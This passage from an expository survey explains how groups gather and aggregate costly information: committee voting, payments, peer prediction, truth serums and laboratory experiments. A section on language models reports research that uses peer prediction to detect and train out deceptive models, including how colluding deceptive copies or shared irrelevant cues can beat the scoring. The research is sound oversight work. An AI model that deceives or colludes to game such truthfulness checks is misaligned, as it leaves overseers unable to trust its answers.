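With the first cost function, x falls in proportion to 1/√n. The expected lead of the correct side and the random variation in the count then both grow in proportion to √n, so a million voters are no more reliable than a hundred. With the second, x falls more slowly, so the lead grows faster than the random variation. In a large enough group, the majority is almost always right even though nearly every voter is still close to guessing.

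According to *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* (2021), Martinelli's general condition is that the first and second derivatives of c are both zero at x = 0, which means the first bits of information must cost almost nothing. This is plausible for voters who pick up political news whether they want to or not, but less so for a referee who has to read forty pages before forming any opinion. Martinelli found in a later paper that if there is a minimum cost nobody can avoid, nobody in a large enough group learns anything. The group can still get it right if some people's costs are arbitrarily close to zero, and large protests also depended on such people.

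*The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* studies signals on a continuous scale and requires only that the marginal cost at zero be zero, which looks like a weaker condition. The paper attributes the difference to Martinelli's coarser signals, but much of it comes from measuring information in different units. The paper defines cost in terms of a signal's precision, the inverse of its variance, and for weak signals precision is proportional to x². A cost proportional to precision is therefore much like a cost of 1.5x². The paper also finds that with such a cost the total information a committee gathers doesn't change with its size, which matches the result for 1.5x².

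The paper also shows that a committee can be too small to start learning. In one example, the initial odds and the stakes together favour one option by nearly 11 to 1. A little information could not overturn that, so it is worthless, and committees of up to eight members gather none. With nine members, each can count on the others to gather enough information to make his own effort worthwhile, so all of them start to learn.

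### Paying the members

If the decision maker has money, she can pay people to learn. *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2020) adds payments to Martinelli's model. It first supposes that everyone can see what a member spends on information, so the whole population can share the cost. In an example with 21 people and a cost of 30x², someone deciding alone is right 52 percent of the time if he pays for all his information himself, and 85 percent if all 21 people share the cost. With shared costs, a committee of three is right 73 percent of the time, and a committee of all 21 is right 69 percent. Gersbach and colleagues prove that a single member does best for costs of the form axᵇ when b is above 1 and at most 2. For larger values of b, a bigger committee can do better.

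If nobody can see what the members spend on information, the decision maker can make their pay depend on the vote count. The simplest scheme pays each member a bonus if the committee is unanimous. Suppose each of 1,001 people must spend 1.5x² to be right with probability ½ + x, so that a vote among all of them would be right 68 percent of the time. They instead appoint a committee of three and promise each member a bonus of 1.5 for a unanimous vote. If two members know the truth for certain, the third can't change the decision, but he risks losing his bonus if he is unsure. He therefore also learns the truth for certain, which costs him 0.375. The decision is always right, and the other 998 people pay less than 0.005 each.

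The scheme needs at least three members, since a committee of one is always unanimous. Larger committees are more expensive. With five members and the same bonus, there is also a second equilibrium in which each member is right only 71 percent of the time, because a member who expects his colleagues to disagree has less reason to work for unanimity. Gersbach and colleagues show that a large enough bonus removes such equilibria.

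The scheme's main weakness is its assumption that members vote as their signals suggest. Three members who agreed to vote "yes" without learning anything would collect the bonus every time. The 2022 version of *Appointed learning for the common good* uses this assumption to rule out such agreements, and argues that anonymous voting makes collusion difficult. This may be true of strangers drawn at random from a large population, but it is doubtful for officers who eat together. Payments for matching one's peers are also vulnerable to collusion.

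The 2022 version also deals with the objection that a democracy cannot take away most people's votes. The committee can vote first, and everyone else can vote after seeing the result. Only the committee members then pay for information, and the rest of the population confirms their choice.

### Whom should she appoint?

A decision maker who cannot pay experts may still be able to choose ones who care enough to work. *Costly Expertise* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) studies a principal who can appoint up to two experts and pick their preferences. The experts choose how accurate their signals will be. The principal cannot see their effort, but everyone sees what they find. She also cannot commit to making a worse decision on purpose, so she always does what looks best to her.

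Suppose the commander thinks both states equally likely and wants to attack only if she is at least 70 percent sure that the enemy is weak. Without advice, she stays put. Gerardi and Yariv find that, under some conditions on costs, she should appoint two officers who lean toward attacking and are more extreme than she is. They should care only about missed opportunities, not failed attacks. She should consult them in turn. If the first finds a strong enemy, she stays put without asking the second. If he finds a weak one, she sends out the second and acts on his finding.

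Under this procedure, the second officer can correct a false report of a weak enemy, but nobody corrects a false report of a strong enemy. The officer who fears missing an opportunity therefore has the most reason to be careful. The payoffs below assume that the marginal cost of accuracy p is (p − ½)/(4(1 − p)).

| Officers appointed | Accuracy | Commander's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.150 |
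| One, of any preference | 83% | −0.083 |
| Two as cautious as she is, in turn | 71% and 81% | −0.082 |
| Two who care only about missed opportunities, at the same time | 81% each | −0.065 |
| Two who care only about missed opportunities, in turn | 82% and 88% | −0.049 |

A second officer who shares her caution hardly helps, because the two work less hard than one would alone. The eager officers make up for this lost effort. Consulting them in turn is better than sending both together, since the second knows that the decision now rests with him. But if the commander were so cautious that she had to be more than 97 percent sure before attacking, even two favourable findings would not persuade her. The officers would know this and make no effort, so she would do best to appoint nobody.

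The opposite advice would apply if a commander had to rely on cheap talk, because reports from officers who always want an attack would give her no information. Their bias is useful here because they can hide a lack of effort but can't hide what they find.

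## Can paying people for matching their peers replace outside verification?

A commander who can reward people only through her decision has little to offer each member of a large group, whether she wants effort or honesty. Money avoids this limit because she can pay each of a thousand officers separately, but the total cost then becomes the problem.

In the earlier example, 98 patrol leaders report to a commander whether they met the enemy, and each wants an action 1/20 higher than she does. If the others are honest, a leader who met nobody can say "yes" and end up 0.04 below his favourite action instead of 0.05, which reduces his squared loss by 0.0009. The commander could compare each report with that of one randomly chosen colleague and pay a bonus if they match. A leader who met nobody has a 2/3 chance of matching if he is honest and a 1/3 chance if he lies, so a bonus of 0.0027 is just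 enough to keep him honest.

Each leader's bonus is tiny because each leader barely affects the action. But paying 98 leaders costs her 0.18 in total, while their honesty is worth only 0.015 more to her than listening to eight of them for free. With more patrols, the total rises towards 0.2. If each leader must also be paid for the effort of going out, the total rises without limit.

She can avoid paying for honesty if she can also impose fines. If she pays 0.0009 for a match and charges 0.0018 for a mismatch, an honest leader breaks even on average, and a liar expects to lose 0.0009, which equals his gain from lying.

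### Side bets in an auction

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, used side bets of this kind to solve a harder problem, which they had first studied in 1985. A seller auctions one object to bidders who know something about each other that she doesn't. Crémer and McLean show when a well-chosen auction can earn her as much as if she knew what each bidder was willing to pay.

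Suppose two bidders each value a painting at either 10 or 20, with equal probability, and their values agree 80 percent of the time. The seller would like to ask each bidder how much he values the painting, sell it to the one who names the higher value, and charge him that value. If they name the same value, she tosses a coin. A bidder who values the painting at 20 makes no profit by saying so. If he says 10, he makes a profit of 10 when the other bidder also says 10 and he wins the toss, so his average profit is 1.

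The seller therefore attaches a bet to the lower answer. Anyone who says 10 receives 1 if the other bidder also says 10, and pays 4 if the other says 20. A bidder whose true value is 10 breaks even on average, but one whose true value is 20 expects to lose 3. That is more than he could gain in the auction by saying 10, so he tells the truth and the seller takes the whole surplus.

Such bets exist if the bidders' beliefs satisfy *convex independence*, which means that no type of bidder has beliefs about the others that are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Suppose a third type of bidder, with a value of 15, had beliefs exactly halfway between those of the other two types. The expected value of any bet to this type would be the average of its expected values to the other two. A bet that was fair for the third type could not lose money for both of the others, so it could not deter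 both from imitating him. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) describes McAfee and Reny's extension to infinitely many types, where a similar condition lets the seller leave the bidders with as little as she likes, though not always with nothing.

In theory, the seller can extract the full surplus even if the bidders' information overlaps only slightly, but the bets must then be very large. If the values agreed only 51 percent of the time, the seller would have to pay about 60 for a match and charge about 62 for a mismatch, when the painting is worth at most 20. Many bidders could not pay that much, and others would refuse the risk. According to *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003), Robert proved that full extraction fails if bidders are risk averse or have limited liability.

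The seller also has to know what each type of bidder believes, and a bidder's beliefs have to reveal his value. If two bidders value the painting differently but expect the same things of their rivals, the seller can't use bets on the rivals' reports to tell them apart. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that the result depends on which priors one considers possible. If the family of priors includes mixtures of its members, and under at least one member bidders with different values can hold the same beliefs, full extraction is typically impossible. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) shows that when bidders have a range of beliefs rather than a single one, full extraction is still possible if those ranges satisfy a version of convex independence.

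### From matching to prediction

A decision maker can use the same bets for the more modest purpose of getting information rather than profit. *Peer prediction* pays people according to how their reports relate to those of others, with no check against the truth. Its simplest form pays everyone a fixed bonus for agreeing with a colleague.

The two officers in the fog are each right 80 percent of the time about an enemy that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Their reports match with probability 0.68 if both are honest and 0.32 if one lies, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both always say "yes, the enemy is strong", their reports always match, and neither has to go and look.

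Plain matching has another defect when one answer is common. Suppose 90 percent of the sellers on a website are good, and each buyer's experience reflects a seller's true quality 80 percent of the time. A buyer who has a bad experience still thinks the seller is good with probability 0.69, and expects another honest buyer to say "good" with probability 0.62. If he wants to match, he should say "good" too. A fine for mismatching doesn't help, because he would pay it more often if he were honest. Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, study how large the reward should be relative to the penalty when people can either report what they observed or give the answer that seemed more likely beforehand. In some cases they find no ratio that meets their conditions for both honesty and willingness to take part.

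In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) solve the problem of common answers by treating each report as a forecast of someone else's. If a buyer says "good", the website calculates a 0.78 probability that the next buyer will say "good"; if he says "bad", the probability is 0.62. The website then pays him according to the forecast's accuracy, using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the highest average score to a forecaster who states his true probabilities. One such rule pays 1 minus the square of the forecast error.

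| His report | Next buyer says "good" | Next buyer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.953 | 0.386 |
| "Bad" | 0.852 | 0.621 |

A buyer with a bad experience expects to earn 0.763 if he reports it honestly and 0.735 if he says "good". A buyer with a good experience expects to earn 0.831 if he reports it honestly and 0.802 if he doesn't. Buyers don't have to calculate any of this, as long as they trust the website to do it correctly and expect the next buyer to be honest.

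Multiplying every payment by the same large number strengthens the incentives without changing which report is best. Adding or subtracting a constant affects only whether people are willing to take part. Miller and colleagues use both adjustments to cover the cost of gathering information. If fines are allowed, average pay need not exceed that cost, but getting honest reports without fines costs more. In the example, the cheapest scheme based on two buyers' reports pays about 8 times the cost of a careful evaluation for agreeing on "good" and 23 times for agreeing on "bad". On average, each buyer receives about 7 times his cost.

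The payments can also outweigh an outside interest, such as a friendship with the seller, if the website knows how large that interest might be. This matters for biased experts, because most work on peer prediction assumes that people don't care how anyone uses their reports. That assumption is closer to true in a large group than in a small one, since no single report changes the decision much. But Miller and colleagues warn that payments large enough to overcome a conflict of interest can also make people work harder than they should.

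With three or more raters, the scheme can balance its budget. Each rater pays for the score of one other rater, and that score depends only on the reports of two people other than the payer, so the payer cannot influence it. If raters report in turn, the last has nobody after him to predict and so no reason to be honest, and then neither does the one before him. Miller and colleagues prevent this by hiding the last three reports until all are in and scoring each against another. For risk-averse raters, they suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of winning a fixed prize.

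None of this rules out blind agreement. If all buyers say "good" regardless of their experience, each earns 0.953, more than any honest buyer expects to earn. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that if a scheme collects only two people's answers to one yes-or-no question, some uninformative equilibrium always pays better than honesty. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a later modification that makes honesty pay best, but its designer must know the full common prior.

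### Asking what others will say

Dražen Prelec found a way to do without that knowledge. In Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many people will give each answer. The score favours answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted.

Let xₖ be the share of people who give answer k, yₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pₖ the respondent's own prediction. As *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* sets out the formula, a respondent who gives answer j scores

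log(xⱼ/yⱼ) + α·Σₖ xₖ·log(pₖ/xₖ),

where α is a positive weight. The first term rewards a surprisingly common answer and the second rewards an accurate prediction.

Suppose a very large number of honest buyers rate one seller on the website where 90 percent of sellers are good. Buyers with a good experience predict that 78 percent will say "good", and those with a bad experience predict 62 percent. If the seller is bad, 80 percent say "bad", although the geometric mean of all the buyers' predictions for "bad" was 34 percent. The first term of the score then takes these values.

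| Answer | Seller is good | Seller is bad |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.07 | −1.17 |
| "Bad" | −0.19 | 0.85 |

A buyer with a bad experience still thinks the seller is probably good, but he expects a score of 0.13 from saying "bad" and −0.31 from saying "good". So he does best to report his experience, even though he expects to be in the minority. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the score is zero, because "good" is exactly as common as predicted.

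The designer no longer needs to know the prior, but the respondents must still share one. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that Prelec's scheme also needs an infinite number of respondents to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium. Later variants work with as few as three. All of these schemes ask people to state probabilities, which Shnayder and colleagues consider cumbersome and error-prone. *Eliciting health beliefs* objects that the predictions require more mental effort and make the scheme harder to understand.

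### Scoring across several tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) removed the reward for blind agreement without asking for predictions. Their scheme needs at least two people and three similar tasks, such as two officers and three enemy posts to inspect. Each officer earns 1 if their reports agree about a post that both inspected, and loses 1 if one officer's report on a second post agrees with the other's report on a third. The officers don't know which posts will be used for the reward and which for the penalty.

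The penalty measures how often the two would agree by chance. If both always say "strong", they earn 1 and lose 1 every time, so their pay is zero. Now assume each post is equally likely to be strong or weak. If both are honest and right 80 percent of the time, they agree about the shared post 68 percent of the time and about the unrelated posts 50 percent of the time, so their average pay is 0.18.

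The scheme also removes the advantage of giving the more common answer, because it subtracts a buyer's chance of matching a report about an unrelated seller from his chance of matching another report about the same seller. If a buyer who had a bad experience says "bad", those chances are 26 and 38 percent, so he earns 0.12 on average. If he says "good", they are 74 and 62 percent, and he loses 0.12 on average.

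Shnayder and colleagues explain the general principle with a table of correlations. For answers i and j, define

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j),

the probability that two honest people give i and j on the same task, minus the probability that they give them on unrelated tasks. Every row and column of this table sums to zero. Someone who ignores his signal spreads his reports evenly over a row or column, so he earns zero on average whatever his colleague does. With two answers and positively correlated signals, honesty pays both people more than any other pair of strategies, except that they would do equally well if both swapped "yes" and "no".

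Paying people for matching their peers can reward misreporting when a question has more than two possible answers and some of them are close together. A student who gives an essay 2 out of 5 expects another student to be more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 3, as well as a 2. Two graders can therefore gain by agreeing to merge grades, for example by reporting a 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 student assessments from online courses, covering 104 questions. The condition that rules out this kind of merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

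Shnayder and colleagues' own scheme, *correlated agreement*, pays for any pair of positively correlated answers (those with a positive Δ), not just for identical ones. No joint strategy pays more than honesty, and ignoring one's signal always pays less. But if "ape" and "monkey" correlate with the same other answers, a person labelling photographs earns the same for either and has no particular reason to distinguish them. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that the designer must know whether each pair of answers is positively or negatively correlated. Shnayder and colleagues show that the designer can estimate this from the reports if there are enough tasks.

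These schemes suit someone who runs a website or a course better than a commander with a single decision to make, because they need many tasks that look alike before anyone examines them. They also guarantee only that honesty pays more on average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies a stronger standard, under which honesty gives at least as good a chance as dishonesty of reaching any given level of pay. Anyone who prefers more money to less will then be honest, whatever their attitude to risk.

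### A cheap shared cue

These schemes pay nothing for blind agreement because it doesn't vary from task to task. Gao and colleagues object that people can easily find something that does vary and base their answers on it. For example, students grading essays can see at a glance how long each one is. If they all call the long essays good and the short ones bad, they agree on every essay without reading any.

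Suppose half the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and a student who reads an essay judges it correctly 80 percent of the time. Honest graders earn 0.18 per essay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, as before. Graders who judge by length always agree about a shared essay and agree about unrelated ones half the time, so they earn 0.5.

Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every scheme that bases payment only on reports and works without knowledge of how the signals are distributed. The reports don't reveal which signal people used. If the scheme pays more for one pattern of signals than for another, the easy cue might happen to have the better-paid pattern. If the easy cue and the careful judgement have the same pattern, people earn the same for reporting either, and the effort of reading makes honesty the worse choice.

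Shnayder and colleagues reply that graders have no reason to switch to a cue if the intended signal can earn more than every alternative. Under correlated agreement, the most that any signal can earn is the sum of its positive Δs. A cue that separates 5 percent of the essays from the rest can earn at most 0.095, less than the 0.18 from honest reading. But the effort of reading counts against honesty, and a cue that everyone sees alike and that splits the essays evenly earns the maximum possible with two answers. A designer can therefore check whether a particular cue would earn more than the intended signal, but this doesn't help her much with essays, which have many visible features.

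Gao and colleagues propose checking some of the reports against a trusted source. Suppose a student will read an essay only if doing so raises his expected pay by at least 0.03, and a teacher who is always right checks a fraction p of the essays. For each checked essay, the student earns 1 if his grade matches hers and loses 1 if his grade for another essay matches her grade for a third. On average, he earns 0.3 per checked essay if he reads the essays and nothing if he grades them by length. If the teacher pays a fixed sum for every essay she doesn't check, he reads as long as 0.3p is at least 0.03, so she has to check only 10 percent. This holds whatever the other students do.

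If she instead pays for agreement between students on the unchecked essays, honest reading pays as well as a shared reliance on length only if

0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 ≥ 0.5(1 − p),

which requires her to check 56 percent. Raising all the rewards tenfold would reduce the first figure to 1 percent but the second only to 52 percent. Peer comparison makes matters worse here because it pays students to coordinate on length, and the checks have to overcome that. Gao and colleagues show that the same ordering holds for all the schemes they knew of that don't require knowledge of the signals, given a free cue that everyone shares and that takes each value equally often.

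Checking a few students can encourage honesty among the rest. In a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues, described by Gao and colleagues, students form a tree. The teacher checks those at the top, and the scheme compares each lower layer with the one above. Honesty at the top makes honesty the best choice in the next layer, and so on down. This requires every student to know which layer he is in.

The most general recent result on rankings also leaves the problem of coordination unsolved. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying two people according to how many pairs of items they put in the same order. If one reviewer ranks three papers A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs. Under a broad class of models, honesty meets the stochastic dominance standard when the other reviewer is honest. Each reviewer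 needs only one peer, and reviewers can differ in ability. But the proof that joint honesty pays best covers only strategies that don't depend on how the items are numbered, so it doesn't cover reviewers who agree to rank the papers in numerical order.

### When the truth comes out later

Sometimes the decision maker learns the state, but only after she has acted. A commander finds out how strong the enemy was once the battle begins, and she can then pay each officer for the accuracy of his forecast. A shared cue is useless to officers paid this way unless it helps them predict the enemy's strength.

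Bloedel and Segal (2023), in *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds*, ask how cheaply a principal can buy a given amount of information with such payments. In their model, many people each choose what to learn about a common state and how much effort to make. If they don't mind risk, a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose value depends on the state, achieves the lowest possible cost. If they are risk averse, no scheme comes close to that cost.

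Bloedel and Segal prove that dividing the work among so many people that each faces only a small gamble doesn't help, even when everyone is informationally small. The principal cannot see how much effort people make or what they have learned, and the combination of the two causes the extra cost. Outside verification therefore removes the problem of coordinated lies but leaves the cost of risk.

Some newer markets try to pay participants without observing an outcome. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes one that may stop at random after each report and pays earlier participants according to how well they predicted the last participant's forecast. Honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in this market, even though nobody observes the outcome. The paper's own design lets traders submit evidence as well as forecasts. The paper notes that the guarantees of peer prediction do not carry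 over directly if the same people both trade and judge each other's evidence, since a trader may profit from the verdict.

### Language models

Developers of language models often want to reward truthful answers to questions that no available judge can answer reliably. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction for this. Several models answer the same question, and a separate, often much smaller model acts as scorer. It estimates how likely one model's answer is, first on its own and then after reading another model's answer. The second model earns

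log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

If an expert's answer raises the probability the scorer assigns to a peer's answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the expert earns log 3, or about 1.1. The scorer doesn't have to know which answer is correct.

In the main training experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

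Small scorers were also good at telling honest models from ones the researchers had instructed to deceive. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the scorer's size, while direct judges did worse than random guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scorer can't solve the problem itself, so its estimate depends heavily on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer distorts that estimate more.

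The scores are less dependable on single questions. In tests that paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest one scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the models involved. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). All the models in these tests date from 2024.

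Under Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Under their second, which allows for different priors, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, with high probability, if there are enough participants and scorers drawn from the same population. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves a similar result for a reward based on the determinant of the table of how often two models give each pair of answers. For two honest models that are each right 80 percent of the time on evenly divided questions, the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16², or 0.09, but it is zero if either model always answers "yes".

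These proofs assume that each model has a single private signal, so Gao and colleagues' objection applies to them. Two models that both based their answers on an irrelevant feature of the question, such as whether it had an even number of words, would raise the determinant to 0.25. Models that learned from similar text may well share such habits without coordinating.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion. In one test with four copies of a model and a scorer of nearly the same size, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the copies were deceptive. With a much smaller scorer, the method resisted deception better and gave mixed results only when three of the four copies were deceptive. Further experiments with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and with models from different families, indicate that the method does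 more than reward similarity to the majority.

Choosing the scorer still takes some outside verification. Qiu and colleagues advise developers to try several models on a small set of questions with known answers and keep the one that works best.

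## What have laboratory experiments found?

The theory often allows several equilibria, and we can't tell from the mathematics alone which one people will play. In a laboratory, an experimenter can assign people the roles of expert and decision maker, draw the state at random and pay everyone as the model prescribes. Because she knows the state, she can see who lied and how the lie affected the decision.

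### One or two committee members

Battaglini and colleagues tested the rival accounts of legislative committees in the laboratory. Under the open rule, the legislature learns everything from two opposed members in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium, but not in Gilligan and Krehbiel's.

In the main experiment, 320 students in Hong Kong each played 30 rounds with changing partners. The state was a number from 0 to 100. One committee member wanted a policy 10 or 20 points above the state, and the other wanted one equally far below it. On the scale from 0 to 1, these are biases of 0.1 and 0.2, both small enough to allow full revelation. In some sessions only one member gave advice.

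The table compares the legislature's average payoff with the predictions. Where there are two predictions, Krishna and Morgan's comes first.

| Committee | Predicted, b = 0.1 | Observed, b = 0.1 | Predicted, b = 0.2 | Observed, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member, open rule | −0.0308 | −0.0134 | −0.0608 | −0.0383 |
| Two members, open rule | 0 or −0.0053 | −0.0094 | 0 or −0.0427 | −0.0307 |
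| Two members, closed rule | −0.0013 or −0.0073 | −0.0131 | −0.0107 or −0.0187 | −0.0368 |

The students fell far short of full revelation. Under the open rule, the legislature's loss more than tripled when the bias doubled, which fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium better than Krishna and Morgan's.

Adding a second member made no statistically significant difference, partly because single members revealed more than the theory predicts, as they usually do in such experiments. But the test was weak, since each average comes from only four separate sets of players. The loss was 30 percent lower with two members than with one at the smaller bias and 20 percent lower at the larger bias, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a second member is useless.

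In more than 95 percent of rounds, one member told the legislature a number above the state and the other a number below it. At the smaller bias, the members' favourite policies were 20 points apart, but their reports were 48 points apart on average. At the larger bias, those gaps were 40 and 75 points. Students playing the legislature tended to choose a policy near the average of the two reports. That gives both members a reason to exaggerate, and many reported the extremes of 0 or 100.

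At the larger bias, the legislature chose almost exactly 50 in 11 percent of rounds, although the state was that close to 50 in only 0.5 percent. Battaglini and colleagues call this the confusion effect, in which people who hear contradictory advice freeze and ignore all of it. But 50 may instead be a sensible choice, because if the members say 0 and 100 in many different states, their reports contain little information.

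Under the closed rule, the proposer asked for his own favourite policy in 70 percent of rounds at the smaller bias and 53 percent at the larger one. He proposed what the legislature would have wanted in only about 3 percent. The resulting policy was on average 6 or 7 points from the legislature's ideal, compared with 1 or 2 points under the open rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted this tilt. They also predicted that the closed rule would bring out more information, but the experiment found no significant difference between the two rules.

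Another 233 students played variants of the game, including one in which they kept the same partners throughout. The patterns were much the same, so keeping the same partners did not lead to full revelation.

### Two experts and two questions

When the state consists of two numbers, Battaglini's construction lets the decision maker learn both without punishing anyone, but she has to combine the reports correctly. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested whether people can do this in an experiment with 249 students at New York University. The state was a pair of compass headings, and two experts who knew both headings each recommended a pair to the decision maker. Because headings run in a circle, every combination of reports described a possible state.

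Full revelation is an equilibrium in all three versions of the game. In the easiest, each expert is unbiased about one heading and wants the other turned 60 degrees too far, so the decision maker only has to follow the unbiased expert on each heading. In the hardest, both experts want the second heading 45 degrees too high, but one wants the first heading 45 degrees too low and the other wants it 45 degrees too high.

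Vespa and Wilson scored the decision makers on a scale from 0 percent, for random guessing, to 100 percent, for perfect knowledge. The decision makers scored 77 percent in the easiest version, 56 percent in the middle one and 39 percent in the hardest. In the easiest version, they chose exactly the right pair, out of 129,600 possibilities, in 58 of 240 choices. In the other two versions combined, they did so in one of 665 choices.

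In an example of the hardest version, the true headings are 100 and 200. The first expert recommends 70 and 230, and the second recommends 160 and 260.

- On the first heading, the experts exaggerate in opposite directions and end up 90 degrees apart, so their exaggerations add up to 90.
- On the second heading, they exaggerate in the same direction and end up 30 degrees apart, so one exaggerated by 30 more than the other.
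- The exaggerations must therefore be 30 and 60, and subtracting them gives 100 and 200.

This works if each expert exaggerates equally on both headings, and most of the experts' exaggerations roughly followed the direction of their bias. But the decision makers treated the two headings as separate problems. On the first, they typically took the average, which is 115 here. On the second, a common approach was to subtract about 45 degrees from the lower recommendation, which gives 185. In the hardest version, the disagreement about one heading should in theory have a weight of one half in the decision about the other, but the estimated weights were close to zero.

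This mistake explains only part of the shortfall. In the hardest version, the students reached 39 percent. With the same expert recommendations, a decision maker would have reached 72 percent by combining the headings correctly, or 59 percent by using the best simple rule for each heading separately. In 28 percent of choices in this version, the students went the wrong way round the circle between two recommendations, an error that could not occur with ordinary numbers.

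Vespa and Wilson suggest that a decision maker who controls the terms of a debate should frame the issues so that each expert is unbiased about one of them. They also describe an experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in which experts revealed significantly less when their recommendations could imply an impossible state, as Ambrus and Takahashi's theory suggests.

### Protests by five or fifty people

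Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini tested the theory that a protest conveys no information if signals are weak and the policymaker is much harder to convince than the citizens. They report 177 subjects in a laboratory and 721 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, although the sessions they list add up to only 163 and 619.

A computer chose a gold or a silver jar with equal probability. Each citizen saw one ball, which matched the jar's colour 60 percent of the time, and could then send the message "Do not choose the Silver Jar." The policymaker saw the number of messages and chose a jar. Everyone earned more when she chose the correct jar, but the size of the rewards differed. In the version with mild conflict, she did best to choose gold if she was at least 52 percent sure the jar was gold, while the citizens wanted her to choose gold if they were at least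 45 percent sure. With sharp conflict, these figures were 77 and 13 percent.

The theory predicts that under sharp conflict, a citizen's message will not depend on the ball he saw. The table gives the share of citizens who protested. The ranges for groups of five cover both the laboratory and online results.

| Ball seen | Mild conflict, 5 citizens | Sharp conflict, 5 citizens | Mild conflict, 50 citizens | Sharp conflict, 50 citizens |
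|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 89–92% | 83–89% | 75% | 82% |
| Silver | 12–15% | 35–40% | 14% | 38% |

Sharp conflict made protests less informative, but they were still quite informative. Policymakers also responded less to the number of protesters. Online, sharp conflict significantly reduced how often policymakers made the choice they would have made if they had seen all the balls. In the laboratory, the reduction was not significant.

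In a further version with sharp conflict, citizens in groups of five saw one another's balls before deciding whether to protest. In theory, this makes an informative protest possible again. Citizens' messages followed the majority of balls in their group more closely, both in the laboratory and online. Policymakers' choices improved significantly in the online groups of five, but not in the laboratory. With fifty citizens, the improvement was significant on one statistical test but not on another, and each fifty-citizen version had only one session.

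The experimenters showed everyone in a group the true colours, so nobody could withhold information or spread a false rumour. The result supports the claim that pooled information makes protests more informative, but doesn't show that people on social media pool their information honestly.

### Buying information before a vote

The theory of costly information predicts that members of a large committee will leave it to others to gather information. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) tested this in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition* by varying the size of the group, the price of a signal and its accuracy. In each of 25 rounds, subjects chose privately whether to buy a signal about which of two equally likely states was true. They then had to vote, and the majority decided.

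In theory, the effect of group size can be abrupt. Suppose a signal is right 70 percent of the time and costs 8 percent of what a correct decision is worth to each member. Buying it raises a voter's chance of being right from 50 to 70 percent, but one vote changes the outcome only when the others are tied, so the signal is worth buying only if that happens at least 40 percent of the time. In a group of three, everyone buys and the majority is right 78 percent of the time. In a group of seven, ties are too rare, so nobody buys and the vote is no better than a coin toss.

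Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the theory predicted behaviour well when signals were perfectly accurate, and larger groups did worse. When signals were noisy, subjects bought more of them than the theory predicted, and larger groups generally did better. The best explanation they found was that people choose somewhat erratically and dislike risk.

Buying more information than the theory predicts can be good for the group. If all seven members in the example bought a signal, the majority would be right 87 percent of the time, and each member would be much better off, even after paying, than if nobody had bought one. A member could do better still by letting the other six pay, but the subjects did this less than the theory predicts.

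In *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026) examine groups that vote on whether to acquire public information. They argue from theory and an experiment that, under some conditions, people vote for it more readily than their own willingness to pay would suggest.

Committees often gather evidence piece by piece and stop when they have heard enough. In *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups*, Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2025) compared how individuals and groups with different voting rules do this. On average, decisions were about as accurate as the theory predicts, but they became less accurate the longer people had been gathering evidence. Groups that used majority rule decided faster and less accurately, and groups that required unanimity were better off, probably because a majority can end the search while others still want more evidence,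 whereas under unanimity any member can prolong it.

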